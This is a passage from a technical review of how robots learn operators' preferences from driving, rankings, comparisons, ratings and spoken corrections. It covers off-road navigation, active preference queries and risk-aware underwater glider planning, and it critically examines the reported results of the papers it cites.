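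The overall size of the weights has no effect on the plan, but it now describes how consistently the operator chooses, with larger weights meaning more consistent choices. With weights (−10, 30), path 1 in the harbour has 10 more units of utility than path 2, and under the model the operator should choose it about 22,000 times as often. With weights (−1, 3), the difference is 1 unit, and the operator should choose path 1 on about 73% of trips.

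Driven routes can leave the operator's trade-off between risk and information unknown. If an operator takes path 1 on 73% of trips, weights of (−1, 3) on risk and information fit those choices, but so do weights of (0, 1), which ignore risk. We can distinguish these two kinds of operator only with maps where risk and information vary separately. A later section covers what happens when risk and information vary together.

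### Four hours of expert driving

In *TravSUITE*, Triest, Shaban and colleagues (2026) apply these ideas to a full-scale all-terrain vehicle. They recorded about four hours of expert driving at two sites in all four seasons, and used roughly half of it for training. The vehicle combines its laser and camera data into a map of the surrounding 100 by 100 metres, with cells 40 centimetres wide. A neural network predicts a cost and a maximum safe speed for each cell. The planner sums the costs along a path and adds a penalty for ending far from the goal.

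To train the network, the program cuts the expert's routes into 50-metre pieces and treats the end of each piece as the goal. It plans its own path there under the current costs, compares the cells the two paths cross, and applies the update. Triest and colleagues call this maximum-entropy learning, but they compare the expert's path with one planned path instead of an average over all paths, so in practice the update is close to the one in maximum-margin planning. The method assumes that the expert's routes are locally optimal.

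A vehicle moving quickly has large gaps in its map, for instance behind bushes. The network therefore also learns map completion, which means using what the vehicle can see now to predict the map that later driving will reveal. The recordings already contain that later driving, so nobody has to label anything. Triest and colleagues measured the distance between planned and expert paths on ground not used for training (lower is better).

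| Method | First site | Second site |
|---|---|---|
| Learned costs with map completion | 1.39 | 1.40 |
| Same network without map completion | 1.77 | 1.54 |
| Smaller network without map completion | 1.52 | 1.50 |
| Map completion first, then learned costs | 1.30 | 1.38 |
| Hand-designed cost with tuned coefficients | 1.46 | 1.40 |

Map completion cut the error by 21% at the first site and 9% at the second, with the same expert routes to learn from. The fourth row shows results for an imitation of CREStE, a 2025 system by Zhang, Sikchi and colleagues. It had the lowest path error at both sites, although it predicted the expert's speeds less well. In the last row, engineers chose the form of the cost function, and the program learned only its coefficients from the expert's routes. This version is closest to the short list of weights that the earlier sections describe, and it lost surprisingly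 little accuracy. At the second site, it did as well as the network that learned the whole cost function.

The vehicle then drove a 1.4-kilometre course in the snow, at the site where most of the recordings had been made. It had to reach a series of waypoints as quickly as possible, on and off the trail, past tall vegetation and man-made obstacles. A safety operator intervened when a collision seemed imminent or the vehicle stopped making progress.

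| Method | Interventions | Of these, collisions | Average speed | Top speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned costs | 2 | 2 | 4.79 m/s | 7.66 m/s |
| Hand-designed cost, tuned | 1 | 1 | 5.23 m/s | 7.72 m/s |
| Smaller network, no map completion | 4 | 1 | 4.33 m/s | 6.84 m/s |
| Learned costs, risk-averse | 1 | 0 | 4.49 m/s | 7.16 m/s |

The table records only eight interventions in total, so one more or one fewer would change the ranking. The abstract reports 80% fewer errors and 5% higher speed, but between the last two rows interventions fell by 75% and average speed rose by about 4%. The hand-designed cost again did well. It needed no more interventions than the risk-averse version and was 16% faster, though its one intervention was a collision. It also used the completed maps and a learned speed limit, so it was far from purely hand-made.

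The clearest failure involved traffic cones, which did not appear in the training data. The version with learned costs planned routes straight through them, and the hand-designed cost hardly distinguished them from the tall plants beside the trail. The unmapped fishing nets posed the same problem.

Risk aversion helped because the network predicts a range of possible costs for each cell. Suppose one cell certainly costs 1.8, while another has an 80% chance of costing 1 and a 20% chance of costing 5. Both cost 1.8 on average, so an ordinary planner treats them alike. A risk-averse planner can instead use the average of the worst fifth of outcomes, a measure called conditional value at risk, which is 1.8 for the first cell and 5 for the second. The cones looked unfamiliar, so the network's predictions for them were spread out, and the planner gave them higher costs and steered the vehicle around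 them into the grass.

The planner became more cautious when the vehicle was going fast and less cautious when it was barely moving. It used the most cautious setting for most of the course and a less cautious one in some areas of dense vegetation. This trade-off between risk and progress kept the vehicle from hitting the cones, but the engineers chose the settings and speed thresholds themselves rather than learning them from the expert's driving.

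A cost map also has trouble with ground whose danger depends on how the vehicle crosses it. *Value Function-Guided MPPI for Hierarchical Planning and Control in Off-Road Autonomous Navigation* (Alavilli, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a steep slope that is safe at low speed but could topple a fast vehicle. A single cost cannot describe both cases. TravSUITE's separate speed limit for each cell partly addresses this problem.

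### Traces from unknown vehicles

Public GPS traces cover far more ground than four hours of expert driving. For *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation* (2026), Viswanath, Gregory and colleagues collected 1,130 kilometres of traces from the mapping project OpenStreetMap. They checked the traces against satellite images and used speed to filter out walkers and stationary vehicles. About two thirds of the distance lay more than five metres from any mapped road or trail. They combined the traces with satellite images, aerial laser scans and map data for 299 areas covering about 1,244 square kilometres.

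No trace crosses most of this ground, and that doesn't make it impassable. Ordinary training would treat unvisited ground as bad and punish the network for suggesting it. Viswanath and colleagues treat it as unknown. They estimate the share π of all ground that belongs to usable corridors, and correct the penalty for suggesting a route:

penalty on unsuitable ground ≈ penalty on all unvisited ground − π × penalty on driven ground

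The subtraction removes the part of the penalty expected to come from good but unvisited ground. Unlike the methods above, this one does not run a planner during training.

The network learns from the traces to predict which corridor a driver would take between two points. The robot's planner uses a second output of the network, which scores how easily a vehicle can cross each cell. The program sets loose targets for these scores: high on mapped roads, fairly high on driven traces, and elsewhere dependent on slope, sudden height changes and how strongly the ground reflects the laser.

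Viswanath and colleagues tested how much these targets matter, using 73 pairs of routes. The routes in each pair had the same endpoints, but one had many traces and the other had few. When the network learned only from the driven corridors, its scores for the two kinds of route differed by just 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference rose to 0.035 with the targets for roads and traces added, to 0.124 with the terrain rules added instead, and to 0.200 with both. Most of the difference in scores between popular routes and merely possible ones therefore depends on terrain rules that engineers wrote.

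On 356 driven routes in areas held back from training, the learned map's best path was typically closer to the driver's than that of any competing map, though the advantage was modest. Separation here means the greatest gap between the two routes when they are compared in order from start to finish. It averaged 61.3 metres for the learned map and 68.4 metres for a hand-designed map with weights tuned separately for each site. The learned map won on 62.5% of the routes without any tuning for the site.

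In field tests, a wheeled robot drove seven routes at two sites that were not in the training data, at up to 2 metres per second. Viswanath and colleagues compared a person driving by remote control, the robot using the learned map with a short-range planner, and the robot using the short-range planner alone. For safety, they tested the planner alone on only four routes. The person drove a total of 1,659 metres on those four routes. The robot with the map drove 5.5% further than the person and needed 2 interventions, while the robot without it drove 13.9% further and needed 14, which gives the reported reduction in interventions of about 85%. Eight of the 14 were on one route. Over all seven routes, the robot with the map averaged 7.4% more distance than the person and needed 8 interventions.

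At one site, the robot without the map climbed an embankment and came dangerously close to a lake, because its sensors could not detect the flat ground beyond. The comparison shows clearly that a map of distant terrain helps. It is weaker evidence for learning that map from people, because the field trials did not include the hand-designed map, which came fairly close to the learned one on recorded routes. Similar route length is also weak evidence of similar priorities, because two equally long routes can cross quite different ground. Near brush, the learned map led the robot to drive more cautiously than the person, who would have driven straight through.

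Even perfect use of the traces would not reveal what one operator prefers. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that someone with stable priorities chose among options that the program can reconstruct. With an uploaded trace, nobody knows the vehicle, the driver's purpose or the routes the driver would have refused. A heavy truck and a light buggy may both follow a muddy track, the truck because it can cross almost any ground and the buggy because its driver enjoys mud. If the first operator in the harbour example takes path 1 and the cautious one takes path 2, a program that treats their trips as one person's will find weights that describe neither. Viswanath and colleagues therefore conclude only that some vehicle got through. Many overlapping traces add weak evidence of what drivers in general prefer.

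### Telling the robot which terrain to prefer

An operator can also tell the robot directly which ground is better. In *STERLING* (Karnan, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a robot first learns to distinguish terrains by how they look and how they feel underfoot, using its cameras and its joint, motion and foot-contact sensors. A program sorts the terrains into groups, the operator ranks the groups, and a small network turns the ranking into penalties for crossing each terrain. In all 35 trials, across seven combinations of place and preference, a four-legged robot reached its goal without crossing ground the operator liked less than the ground on the operator's own route. The operator was the paper's first author. The robot also walked a three-mile trail with two manual interventions.

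A new ranking meant retraining the last step. *PACER* (Mao, Warnell and colleagues, 2024) removed the need for retraining. The operator gives the robot three pairs of terrain photographs, with the preferred terrain first in each pair. A network takes these pairs and an overhead view of the surroundings and produces a cost map directly.

Mao and colleagues trained the network on shuffled preferences and artificial terrains as well as realistic ones, so that it would follow the pairs even when the preferences were unusual. When they reversed the preferences on familiar ground, this extra training raised the share of the planned path that lay on the operator's favorite terrain from 19% to 70%. But it lowered that share from 96% to 77% when the preferences were realistic.

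On a real wheeled robot, PACER succeeded in 19 of 20 trials, compared with 12 for a system that recognizes fixed terrain types and 6 for STERLING. All the trials took place on one campus with realistic preferences. STERLING had a perfect score in an earlier test, so such results depend heavily on the setting. In this test it had learned from a different robot, and it often failed by just grazing the wrong terrain. Neither paper tested how easily ordinary users could state their preferences.

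Rankings also leave out how much more an operator minds one terrain than another. Mao and colleagues trained their network with evenly spaced costs, so a ranking of concrete, pebbles, grass, loose marble and bush becomes 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 per metre. Suppose the robot can cross 10 metres of grass or go round on 15 metres of pebbles. The grass costs 5 and the pebbles 3.75, so it goes round. An operator who minds grass only slightly more than pebbles would go straight across, but would give the robot the same ranking. STERLING has the same gap, and Karnan and colleagues acknowledge that a ranking does not determine the costs. A driven route contains some of this information. If the operator drives round the grass, grass must cost at least 1.5 times as much per metre as pebbles.

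### Learning from a few minutes of driving

A driver can teach these preferences quickly if the features are few and already known. In *Learning Autonomy* (Nagariya, Filev and colleagues, 2025), the robot always chooses among 21 curved paths. Five numbers describe each path: the shares of it on mud, rock, water and impassable ground, and how close it stays to a given route. A small network learns to predict which path the driver picks.

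The driver followed a fixed order of preference, with mud best, then rock, water and impassable ground. Training used about five minutes of driving, which gave 2,726 samples. Whenever the driver had a choice of terrains during training, the options were neighbours in this order, such as mud and rock. The robot then made the expected choice in all seven test scenarios, which included new shapes and new combinations such as mud beside impassable ground. The network had therefore combined separate comparisons into a consistent order, although seven scenarios are not many.

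All the experiments ran in a simulator, although the abstract mentions "real-world demonstrations". The simulator also provided the exact terrain type of each pixel, which a real vehicle would have to recognize for itself.

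## Learning from comparisons, ratings and instructions

A scientist planning a survey for several robots may find it hard to draw good routes for all of them, but can still say which of two finished plans is better. Bıyık and co-authors also point out that people are unwilling, and often unable, to demonstrate every situation a robot might meet. People may not want the robot to copy them, either. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) cites driving studies suggesting that people prefer an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do.

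In a comparison, the robot shows the operator path A and path B, and the operator picks one. People sometimes pick the path with the lower utility, especially when the two are close, so the usual model gives only a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β w · [φ(A) − φ(B)]))

The number β describes how consistent the operator's answers are. At β = 0 the operator picks either path with equal probability, and at a very large β the operator almost always picks the better one. The maximum-entropy model for driven routes gives the same formula when there are only two paths and β is 1.

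Doubling every weight and halving β leaves the model's predictions unchanged, so researchers usually fix either β or the scale of the weights. A low β can also mean that the robot's model lacks a feature the operator cares about, which a later section covers.

### What one answer reveals

Suppose the robot allows for only two kinds of operator and treats them as equally likely. One has weights of (−1, 3) for risk and information, and the other, more cautious, has (−3, 3). The robot asks about the two harbour paths (risk 3 with information 2, and risk 1 with information 1) and assumes β = 1.

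| | Weights (−1, 3) | Weights (−3, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of path 1 minus path 2 | +1 | −3 |
| Chance of picking path 1 | 73.1% | 4.7% |
| Robot's belief before the answer | 50% | 50% |
| Belief if the operator picks path 1 | 93.9% | 6.1% |
| Belief if the operator picks path 2 | 22.0% | 78.0% |

To update its belief, the robot multiplies each candidate's probability by the chance that an operator with those weights would give this answer, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the operator picks path 1, the products are 0.366 and 0.024, so the first candidate's probability rises to 93.9%. Picking path 2 is weaker evidence, because an operator with weights of (−1, 3) would also do that about 27% of the time. If the robot assumes the operator answers less consistently, with β = 0.5, picking path 1 raises the first candidate's probability only to 77%.

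A mistaken answer does less harm here than in the basic coactive update, which moves the weights by the full step whether or not the correction makes sense. In this model, a mistake makes the right candidate less probable, but later answers can raise its probability again. This protection depends on β: if β is set to assume that the operator is almost perfectly consistent, one mistake will almost rule out the right weights.

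### Choosing the next question

Operators won't answer hundreds of questions, so the robot should choose its questions well. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) chose each question to rule out as much of the space of candidate weights as possible. In simulated driving, their method found the desired weights faster than methods that did not choose their questions. They then tested it with people.

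Later methods choose the question with the most expected information, which is the average reduction in uncertainty about the weights. In the example above, the robot starts with 1 bit of uncertainty, the same as for a fair coin toss. Asking about the two harbour paths leaves 0.59 bits on average, so the question provides 0.41 bits of expected information. A question about two paths with identical features provides none, because both kinds of operator would answer at random.

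But some information about the weights makes no difference to the plan. Operators with ratios of 3 and 30 both want path 1, so in this harbour the robot gains nothing by finding out which one it has. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, therefore choose questions by the regret that a wrong guess would cause. The program takes two candidate lists of weights, w₁ and w₂, and finds the best path for each, A and B. It then scores the question "A or B?" as

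P(w₁) × P(w₂) × [regret of A if w₂ is right + regret of B if w₁ is right]

and asks the question with the highest score. Wilde and colleagues measure regret as a ratio of costs, but lost utility shows the idea just as well. With candidates (−10, 30) and (−30, 30), taking path 1 would cost the cautious operator 30 units and taking path 2 would cost the other operator 10, for a sum of 40. With candidates (−10, 30) and (−10, 300), the best path is the same and the sum is zero.

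They compared this regret rule with an information-based one in three simulations, each repeated 200 times with 10 questions. In a driving task with four features, the two rules produced equally good paths, although the information-based rule came closer to the true weights. The regret rule did better as the number of features grew. In a task with 19 features, where a robot had to respect a user's preferences about 18 areas of a building or site, the regret rule found the best path in nearly all trials after five questions, while the information-based rule still had an average error of about 15% after eight.

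The questions were also easier to answer. In the simple driving task, the simulated user gave the right answer with an average probability of 94%, compared with 84% under the information-based rule. When choosing the wrong path would cause a lot of regret, the two paths differ a lot in utility, so the better one is easier to pick. But the study didn't test real people, who may find two very different paths hard to compare for reasons the formula leaves out.

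Wilde and colleagues also checked which kind of error predicts how well the robot will do in a new place. In the four-feature driving task, the loss on the training scene correlated at 0.92 with the loss on new scenes, while the error in the weights correlated at only 0.28. This is a good reason to doubt results that report only distance from the true weights, as Somers and Hollinger's simulations did. In the task with 18 areas, neither measure predicted how well the robot would do in a new place. Each feature there belonged to one place, so the robot learned nothing about the rest of the map from a trip through one part.

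### Twenty questions about a survey

In *Learning Submodular Objectives for Team Environmental Monitoring*, Wilde, Sadeghi and Smith (2021) applied the regret rule to a field problem. Two robots leave the same depot to collect data from 17 protected areas on a real map, but they can't travel far enough to visit them all. A scientist can easily mark the areas on a map but would find it harder to give each one a numerical value, particularly since a second visit to the same area may be worth less than the first.

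To handle repeat visits, the program gives each area three features. The first counts essentially only the first visit, the second halves the value of every further visit, and the third counts all visits equally. The utility is still a weighted sum, now with 51 weights. This is the same method as adding a feature for an operator's risk ceiling, and it works here because the engineers knew what kind of curve to expect.

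For each question, the scientist compares their favourite plan so far with one new plan. To create the new plan, the program looks for weights that agree with the earlier answers but make the favourite look as bad as possible, then plans a set of tours using those weights. If the scientist still prefers the favourite, the program rules those weights out. To allow for mistaken answers, it repeats the search on ten copies of the record, randomly reversing some of the answers in each.

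The simulated scientists (β = 20) picked the better plan in only 84% of randomly chosen comparisons, although a β that high suggests almost no errors. The table shows what share of the best known plan's reward the robots collected after 20 questions.

| Way of choosing questions | Share of best reward |
|---|---|
| Maximum regret | 95% |
| Expected information | 82% |
| Random, but consistent with earlier answers | 75% |
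| Random | 68% |

The regret rule reached 82% after only two questions. After 12, its plans were as good as those the robots would have made if the scientist had given them the exact value of every area but not the effect of repeat visits. The comparison with expected information is a little unfair, because the original version of that method failed with so many weights and Wilde and colleagues had to adapt it. With four robots and 20 randomly generated areas, the regret rule reached 89% and the others between 68% and 72%. Wilde and colleagues left field trials to future work.

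### Combining ratings with rankings

Like the terrain rankings in the previous section, such as "pebbles before grass", a comparison shows which option an operator prefers but not by how much. Many comparisons together can narrow down the strength of the preference, but a rating shows it directly. If an operator gives three survey plans 9, 8 and 2 out of 10, the first two are close and the third is poor. However, people may find it hard to use a scale consistently from one plan to the next.

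In *Efficiently Learning Human Preferences for Robot Autonomy*, a thesis from Oregon State University, Somers (2022) has the robot show the operator candidate missions and ask sometimes for a rating and sometimes for a ranking. The robot uses the answers to estimate how much the operator likes different mission priorities. It does this with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates a smooth function from scattered data and gives the uncertainty of the estimate at every point. The robot uses this uncertainty to choose its next question, concentrating on finding the range of priorities the operator likes best.

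A ranking gives general information about how several points compare, and a rating gives specific information about one point. Somers links both to the same function through a custom probit, an S-shaped curve much like the one in the choice model. The probit converts strength of preference into the probability of an answer. It also allows for the different strengths of the two kinds of question, so the robot doesn't have to treat a rating of 8 and a first-place ranking as equally informative.

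Somers tested the rating and ranking method on simulated lake-monitoring missions and reports that it learned an operator's preferences efficiently and accurately. The thesis also includes a lake trial with an EcoMapper AUV, but that trial used the coactive method, so the evidence for the rating and ranking method comes only from simulation.

A Gaussian process can also replace the weighted sum. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* learns a utility this way from comparisons alone. In principle, such a utility could change slope at an operator's risk ceiling even if no one specified in advance that a ceiling exists, but the operator no longer has a short list of weights to read or adjust.

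### Which images to send to a scientist

In all these methods, the operator answers questions before the mission. With the underwater robot of Jamieson and colleagues, a scientist answers them during the mission, over a link with so little bandwidth that the robot takes pictures much faster than it can send them. The scientist marks each picture that arrives as interesting or not, and the robot's reward is the number of interesting pictures it collects. The robot has to decide both where to go and which picture to send next.

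The robot can't learn much about raw pixels from a few answers, so it describes each picture by a small set of topics, which are recurring visual patterns that a program finds without labels. A picture might be 70% one topic and 30% another. To predict the probability that the scientist will find the picture interesting, the robot takes a weighted sum of these shares and passes it through the same S-shaped curve as in the choice model. It also predicts which topics it would see along each possible path and follows the path with the most predicted interest.

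For every picture the scientist hasn't seen, the robot works out whether an answer would change its route:

1. It pretends that the scientist has called the picture interesting, retrains its model and plans again.
2. It calculates how much better the new path is than the old one according to the retrained model.
3. It does the same for the answer "not interesting".
4. It averages the two gains, weighted by how likely each answer is.

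The robot sends the operator the picture with the highest average gain. Suppose one picture has a 30% chance of being interesting. If the operator says it is, the robot will move to a different patch of seabed, where it expects to find four additional interesting pictures. Otherwise, it will stay on course. Asking about this picture therefore gains an average of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 interesting pictures. Another picture has a 50% chance of being interesting, but the robot would stay on course whatever the operator said. Asking about that picture gains nothing, even though the answer is more uncertain.

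Jamieson and colleagues compared the regret rule with three others in 69,120 simulated missions. The other rules picked pictures at random, at regular intervals or by expected information. The simulations used 30 artificial maps made of random patches, and 30 different patterns of interest generated from expert annotations of a photograph of a coral reef near Kahoʻolawe in Hawaii. The regret rule matched or beat the others at every bandwidth, and collected up to 17% more reward per mission than the next-best rule. The choice of rule mattered least when the link was fast enough to send almost everything, or so slow that the robot barely learned anything before the mission ended.

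Planning around the scientist's answers mattered far more than the choice of question. Robots that adapted their routes collected up to 29.7% more reward than those following fixed back-and-forth survey lines when the link was very slow, and up to 230% more when it was fast.

The information-based rule produced a more accurate map of interest than the regret rule but collected less. Jamieson and colleagues conclude that information is the better criterion for training before a mission and regret the better one during it. The survey results of Wilde and colleagues cast some doubt on using information for training before a mission, since their regret rule also did better when all the questions were asked beforehand. The better criterion for such training depends on whether the goal is an accurate model or a good plan.

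These simulations simplified the robot's task. It moved and observed without error, and even on the reef it received the experts' labels instead of having to recognize corals in murky water. The scientist's answers were also simulated. The method learns what counts as information, which is one of the operator's features, but not how much risk that information would justify.

### Explaining a correction in words

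A comparison or a correction shows what a person prefers but not why. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) dealt with this by asking people which path they preferred and which feature was responsible for their choice. Language models can extract the same information from an ordinary remark.

In *QuickLAP*, Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025) consider a driver who steers a semi-autonomous car away from a traffic cone. The swerve also takes the car away from the centre of its lane, so a robot that learns from the movement alone may conclude that the driver likes driving off-centre. If the driver also says "Stay far from the cones!", the reason for the swerve is clear. "Stay away!" would be vague on its own, but the movement shows what the driver probably meant.

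QuickLAP passes the remark to a language model, together with the features that the correction changed and a description of the scene. A first call marks which features the remark is about. A second suggests how much each of those weights should change, and how confident the robot should be in that suggestion. The update for each weight can be written as a weighted average:

change in wᵢ = (1 − kᵢ) × vᵢΔᵢ + kᵢ × μᵢ

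Here Δᵢ is the change that the correction causes in the feature, and μᵢ is the weight change that the language model suggests. The number kᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the model's confidence. The number vᵢ sets how freely the weight can move and is close to zero for features the remark does not concern. Without language, the update is vᵢΔᵢ, which has the same form as the coactive update.

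Suppose the swerve increases the car's distance from the cone by 1 and its distance from the lane centre by 1. With v = 1 for both, the movement alone would raise both weights by 1. If the driver also mentions the cones, and the language model outputs a change of 2 with high confidence (k = 0.9), the cone weight rises by 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.9. For the lane, v drops to 0.01, so the weight barely changes. If the driver says only "Be careful", the model might output a change of 0.5 with k = 0.1, and the cone weight would rise by 0.95, almost entirely because of the swerve.

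In simulation, Abi Nader and colleagues measured the error in the learned weights after rescaling them to a common length. On a road with a cone and a puddle, the error was 0.59 with corrections alone, 0.30 when language only selected which weights to update, and 0.08 with QuickLAP. For a robot arm moving around a block, the error fell from 0.10 to 0.04, a reduction of 56%, which is less than the "over 70%" in the abstract.

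A version that used only the language model's suggestions did about as well as the full method in these simulations. The language model still received a description of the correction, and the simulated remarks closely matched the robot's features, which helps explain the result. However, when 15 non-experts taught a simulated car with a steering wheel and their voices, they said things like "move to the right lane", which does not correspond to any single feature. In this test, the full method had a significantly lower error than either language or corrections alone. Participants ranked it first on average, but did not find it significantly easier to use than corrections alone.

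Participants first watched the behaviour they were supposed to teach, so the study shows that people can pass on a given set of priorities through QuickLAP, but provides little evidence about whether they could express their own. A smaller study with 12 experts and a robot arm had the same design. All testing took place in simulators and the laboratory. Each correction took roughly three to six seconds to process, which is slow for a car but would hardly matter to someone reviewing an AUV's plan on deck.

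Earlier search-and-rescue research combined other kinds of input in a similar way. Operators could state their priorities, describe what they knew about areas drawn on the map, and mark example waypoints. A probabilistic model combined these into a map of where the operator wanted the robot to search, and the robot's planner used that map as its reward. The researchers built the preferences from scratch for each mission because no two incidents are the same and there is little data from earlier ones.

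### Preferences that depend on the surroundings

A single list of weights applies everywhere, but people often want a robot to behave differently in different places. In *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation*, Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) let the weights change with what the robot's camera shows. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, lists the type of room, the lighting, the objects and whether people are present. A language model turns the user's instructions into written rules, such as keeping away from people in kitchens, which the user can read and edit. Another model call combines the rules with the current scene and produces four weights between 0 and 1, for efficiency, distance from obstacles, distance from people and speed. The navigation program was trained with many combinations of weights, so it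 can switch to new ones without retraining.

Sethuraman and colleagues wrote reference weights by hand for 27 indoor scenes and compared the output of four language models with them. The best model was off by 0.10 on average and the worst by 0.44. The vision model they chose recognized the type of room in 98.6% of 70 test images but found only 53.6% of the objects. A robot can't apply a rule about fragile bottles if it doesn't detect the bottles. They tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones would probably miss fewer objects.

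In a study with 24 people, participants entered their preferences through a screen interface and rated the resulting rules above 6 out of 7 on average, but they never saw a robot act on those rules. Separate trials tested a wheeled robot in an office, a home kitchen and a supermarket, with five runs for each setting. In all three places, the robot stayed further from people when told to. The kitchen results also show an unwanted side effect.

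| Instruction in the kitchen | Average speed | Distance from person | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 m/s | 1.42 m | 3.26 m |
| Keep away from people | 0.09 m/s | 2.01 m | 3.88 m |
| Take an efficient route | 0.09 m/s | 1.94 m | 2.96 m |

When asked for efficiency, the robot took a path 9% shorter but drove so slowly that the trip lasted about 33 seconds instead of 14. The efficiency weight worked as intended, since it was defined to favor short paths, but many users would have meant a quick trip. The system would not catch this misunderstanding, because the language model converts words straight into numbers and the user never compares the resulting paths. An easy check would be to show the user two of these paths and ask which is better.

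The system is also slow to respond to changes. On the robot, describing the scene took about 9.6 seconds and producing new weights took another 3.3. The robot kept driving under its old weights in the meantime, and a normal run in the office lasted only about 12 seconds. If someone had walked into view halfway through, the robot would have reached its goal before the new weights were ready.

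## Planning with the learned weights

Once the weights are learned, a planner has to turn them into a route that a real vehicle can follow. Somers and Hollinger do this for underwater gliders, slow AUVs that move by changing their buoyancy. The scientist marks a series of waypoints where the data should be good, and the planner moves them to reduce the chance that the glider hits a ship or runs aground. Hollinger and Sukhatme had already presented the same planner, without the learning, in *Trajectory Learning for Human-robot Scientific Data Collection*.

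The planner has no map of what interests the scientist. It treats any distance from the waypoints as a loss and looks for the route with the smallest value of

D(route) + α × R(route)

D is the deviation and R is the expected risk. A larger α favours safety. If deviation is in kilometres and risk is the chance of a collision, α = 100 means the operator would accept 1 km of deviation to remove one percentage point of risk. At α = 1000, the operator would accept 10 km.

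Somers and Hollinger print the objective as R + α × D, the form introduced earlier, in which a larger α keeps the glider closer to the drawn route. But in their planner's rule for scoring waypoints, and in their results, α multiplies the risk instead, as it does in Hollinger and Sukhatme's work. The two forms express the same preference if one α is the reciprocal of the other, so 0.01 in the printed form is 100 in the planner. An engineer who learned 0.01 in the printed form and entered it unchanged in the planner would get a glider that almost ignores ships. From here on, α multiplies the risk.

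Another problem is that the simulated corrections taught the program how the operator trades risk against information, while the glider planner needs the trade between risk and deviation. Somers and Hollinger treat both as the same α, but converting one into the other requires knowing how much information is lost per kilometre of deviation. Moving a waypoint by 800 metres may lose no information in the middle of a large algal bloom but ruin the sample at the edge of a small one.

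### Predicting where the glider will surface

A glider travels at about 0.3 metres per second, so currents easily push it off course. Between waypoints it dives and navigates by dead reckoning, estimating its position from its speed and heading. It can therefore surface well away from its target, and surfacing in a shipping lane is one of the main dangers. The planner has to score a waypoint by where the glider is likely to surface.

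Planning starts by predicting the currents from known values with a Gaussian process, the kind of model Somers later used for ratings and rankings. The usual measure of the model's uncertainty depends on where and when the data were taken, not on whether they agree. Earlier research found that this measure corresponds poorly to the real errors in forecasts of currents. The planner can instead use the interpolation variance, which averages the squared differences between the nearby data and the prediction.

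Suppose two nearby data points count equally. If both give a current of 0.2 metres per second, the prediction is 0.2 and the interpolation variance is zero. If one gives 0 and the other 0.4, the prediction is still 0.2, but the variance is 0.04, or a typical error of 0.2 metres per second. A steady error of that size would carry the glider about 2.2 km off course over a three-hour dive. The usual measure would be the same for both pairs of data points.

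The planner then works through the scientist's waypoints in order:

1. It takes a possible target and simulates many dives towards it, drawing the currents at random from the predicted range each time.
2. It counts where the simulated dives end. If 30 out of 100 end in a shipping lane, it puts the probability of surfacing there at 30%.
3. It calculates the deviation plus α times the risk for every surfacing place and averages these costs, weighted by probability.
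4. It repeats this for all the other possible targets, replaces the waypoint with the cheapest one, and moves on to the next waypoint.

In symbols, the expected cost of aiming for target a from position s is

C(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [ΔD(s′) + α × ΔR(s′)]

where T is the share of simulated dives that end at s′, and ΔD and ΔR are the deviation and risk that surfacing there would add.

For example, a waypoint might lie near a shipping lane. When the glider aims for it, 70% of the simulated dives surface at the waypoint, where the risk is 1%, and 30% drift 1 km into the lane, where the risk is 5%. The planner also considers two other targets. With the first, 1 km further from the lane, 80% of the dives end on target, where the risk is 0.2%, and the other 20% drift back to the original waypoint. With the second, 3 km away in calm water, every dive ends on target, where the risk is 0.05%.

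| Target | Expected deviation | Expected risk | Cost at α = 10 | Cost at α = 100 | Cost at α = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist's waypoint | 0.3 km | 2.2% | **0.52** | 2.50 | 22.3 |
| 1 km away | 0.8 km | 0.36% | 0.84 | **1.16** | 4.4 |
| 3 km away | 3.0 km | 0.05% | 3.01 | 3.05 | **3.5** |

The route depends on α, but the exact value often doesn't matter. The middle target, for example, is the best choice for any α between about 27 and 710. Even the scientist's waypoint has an expected deviation, because the glider may not surface there.

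The objective has no separate penalty for uncertain currents, but uncertainty still counts against a target by spreading out the simulated surfacing points, so that more of them fall in the lane. The spread may be too narrow if the program draws the current at each point along a dive independently, as the description suggests. Independent errors partly cancel, whereas real forecast errors often stay in the same direction for hours. With nine independent errors of 0.2 metres per second over the three-hour dive, the simulated drift would typically be about 0.7 km, compared with 2.2 km for a constant error of the same size, and the planner would underestimate the risk near the lane.

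### The test off southern California

Hollinger and Sukhatme simulated a Slocum, a common commercial glider, in the Southern California Bight, the coastal water off Los Angeles. The forecasts of ocean currents came from a model run by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), and the model gave no uncertainties of its own. The risk map came from position reports that ships broadcast from January through May 2010.

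The possible targets formed a grid of 40 × 40 points. A route with six waypoints has about 10¹⁹ possible combinations, too many to check. Choosing the waypoints one after another requires only 9,600 evaluations, and planning took less than a second on a desktop computer. Estimating the uncertainty of the currents took about five minutes, but the program does that only once a day.

In one example, the user sent the glider into a risky harbour area to collect data. The planner kept the route in the harbour but moved it out of the shipping lanes and away from the most dangerous spots. The new route also passed through water where the forecast of currents was more certain.

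The main comparison tested α = 100 and α = 1000 on routes with two to six waypoints, averaging each result over 20 user-drawn routes. The higher value gave safer routes that strayed further from the waypoints. In some cases, the risk fell by up to 51% for less than 0.8 km of deviation. A cut of that size would reduce a 6% chance of collision to about 3%, which seems well worth the deviation.

The 51% reduction in risk is the best case, and it was calculated without putting a glider in the water. The traffic data were three years older than the ocean current data, which were for 24 April 2013. The risk map's values only correlate with the chance of hitting a ship. If they are twice the true probabilities, α = 100 means 2 km of deviation per percentage point of true collision probability.

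Somers and Hollinger repeat this simulation and describe the harbour route as planned with the learned α. But the example and the 51% figure already appear in the earlier paper, which had no learning from corrections. The result is therefore good evidence that the planner, given a value of α, can reduce risk while giving up little else, but it is no evidence that the learned value was the right one.

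### Why a route can still be bad

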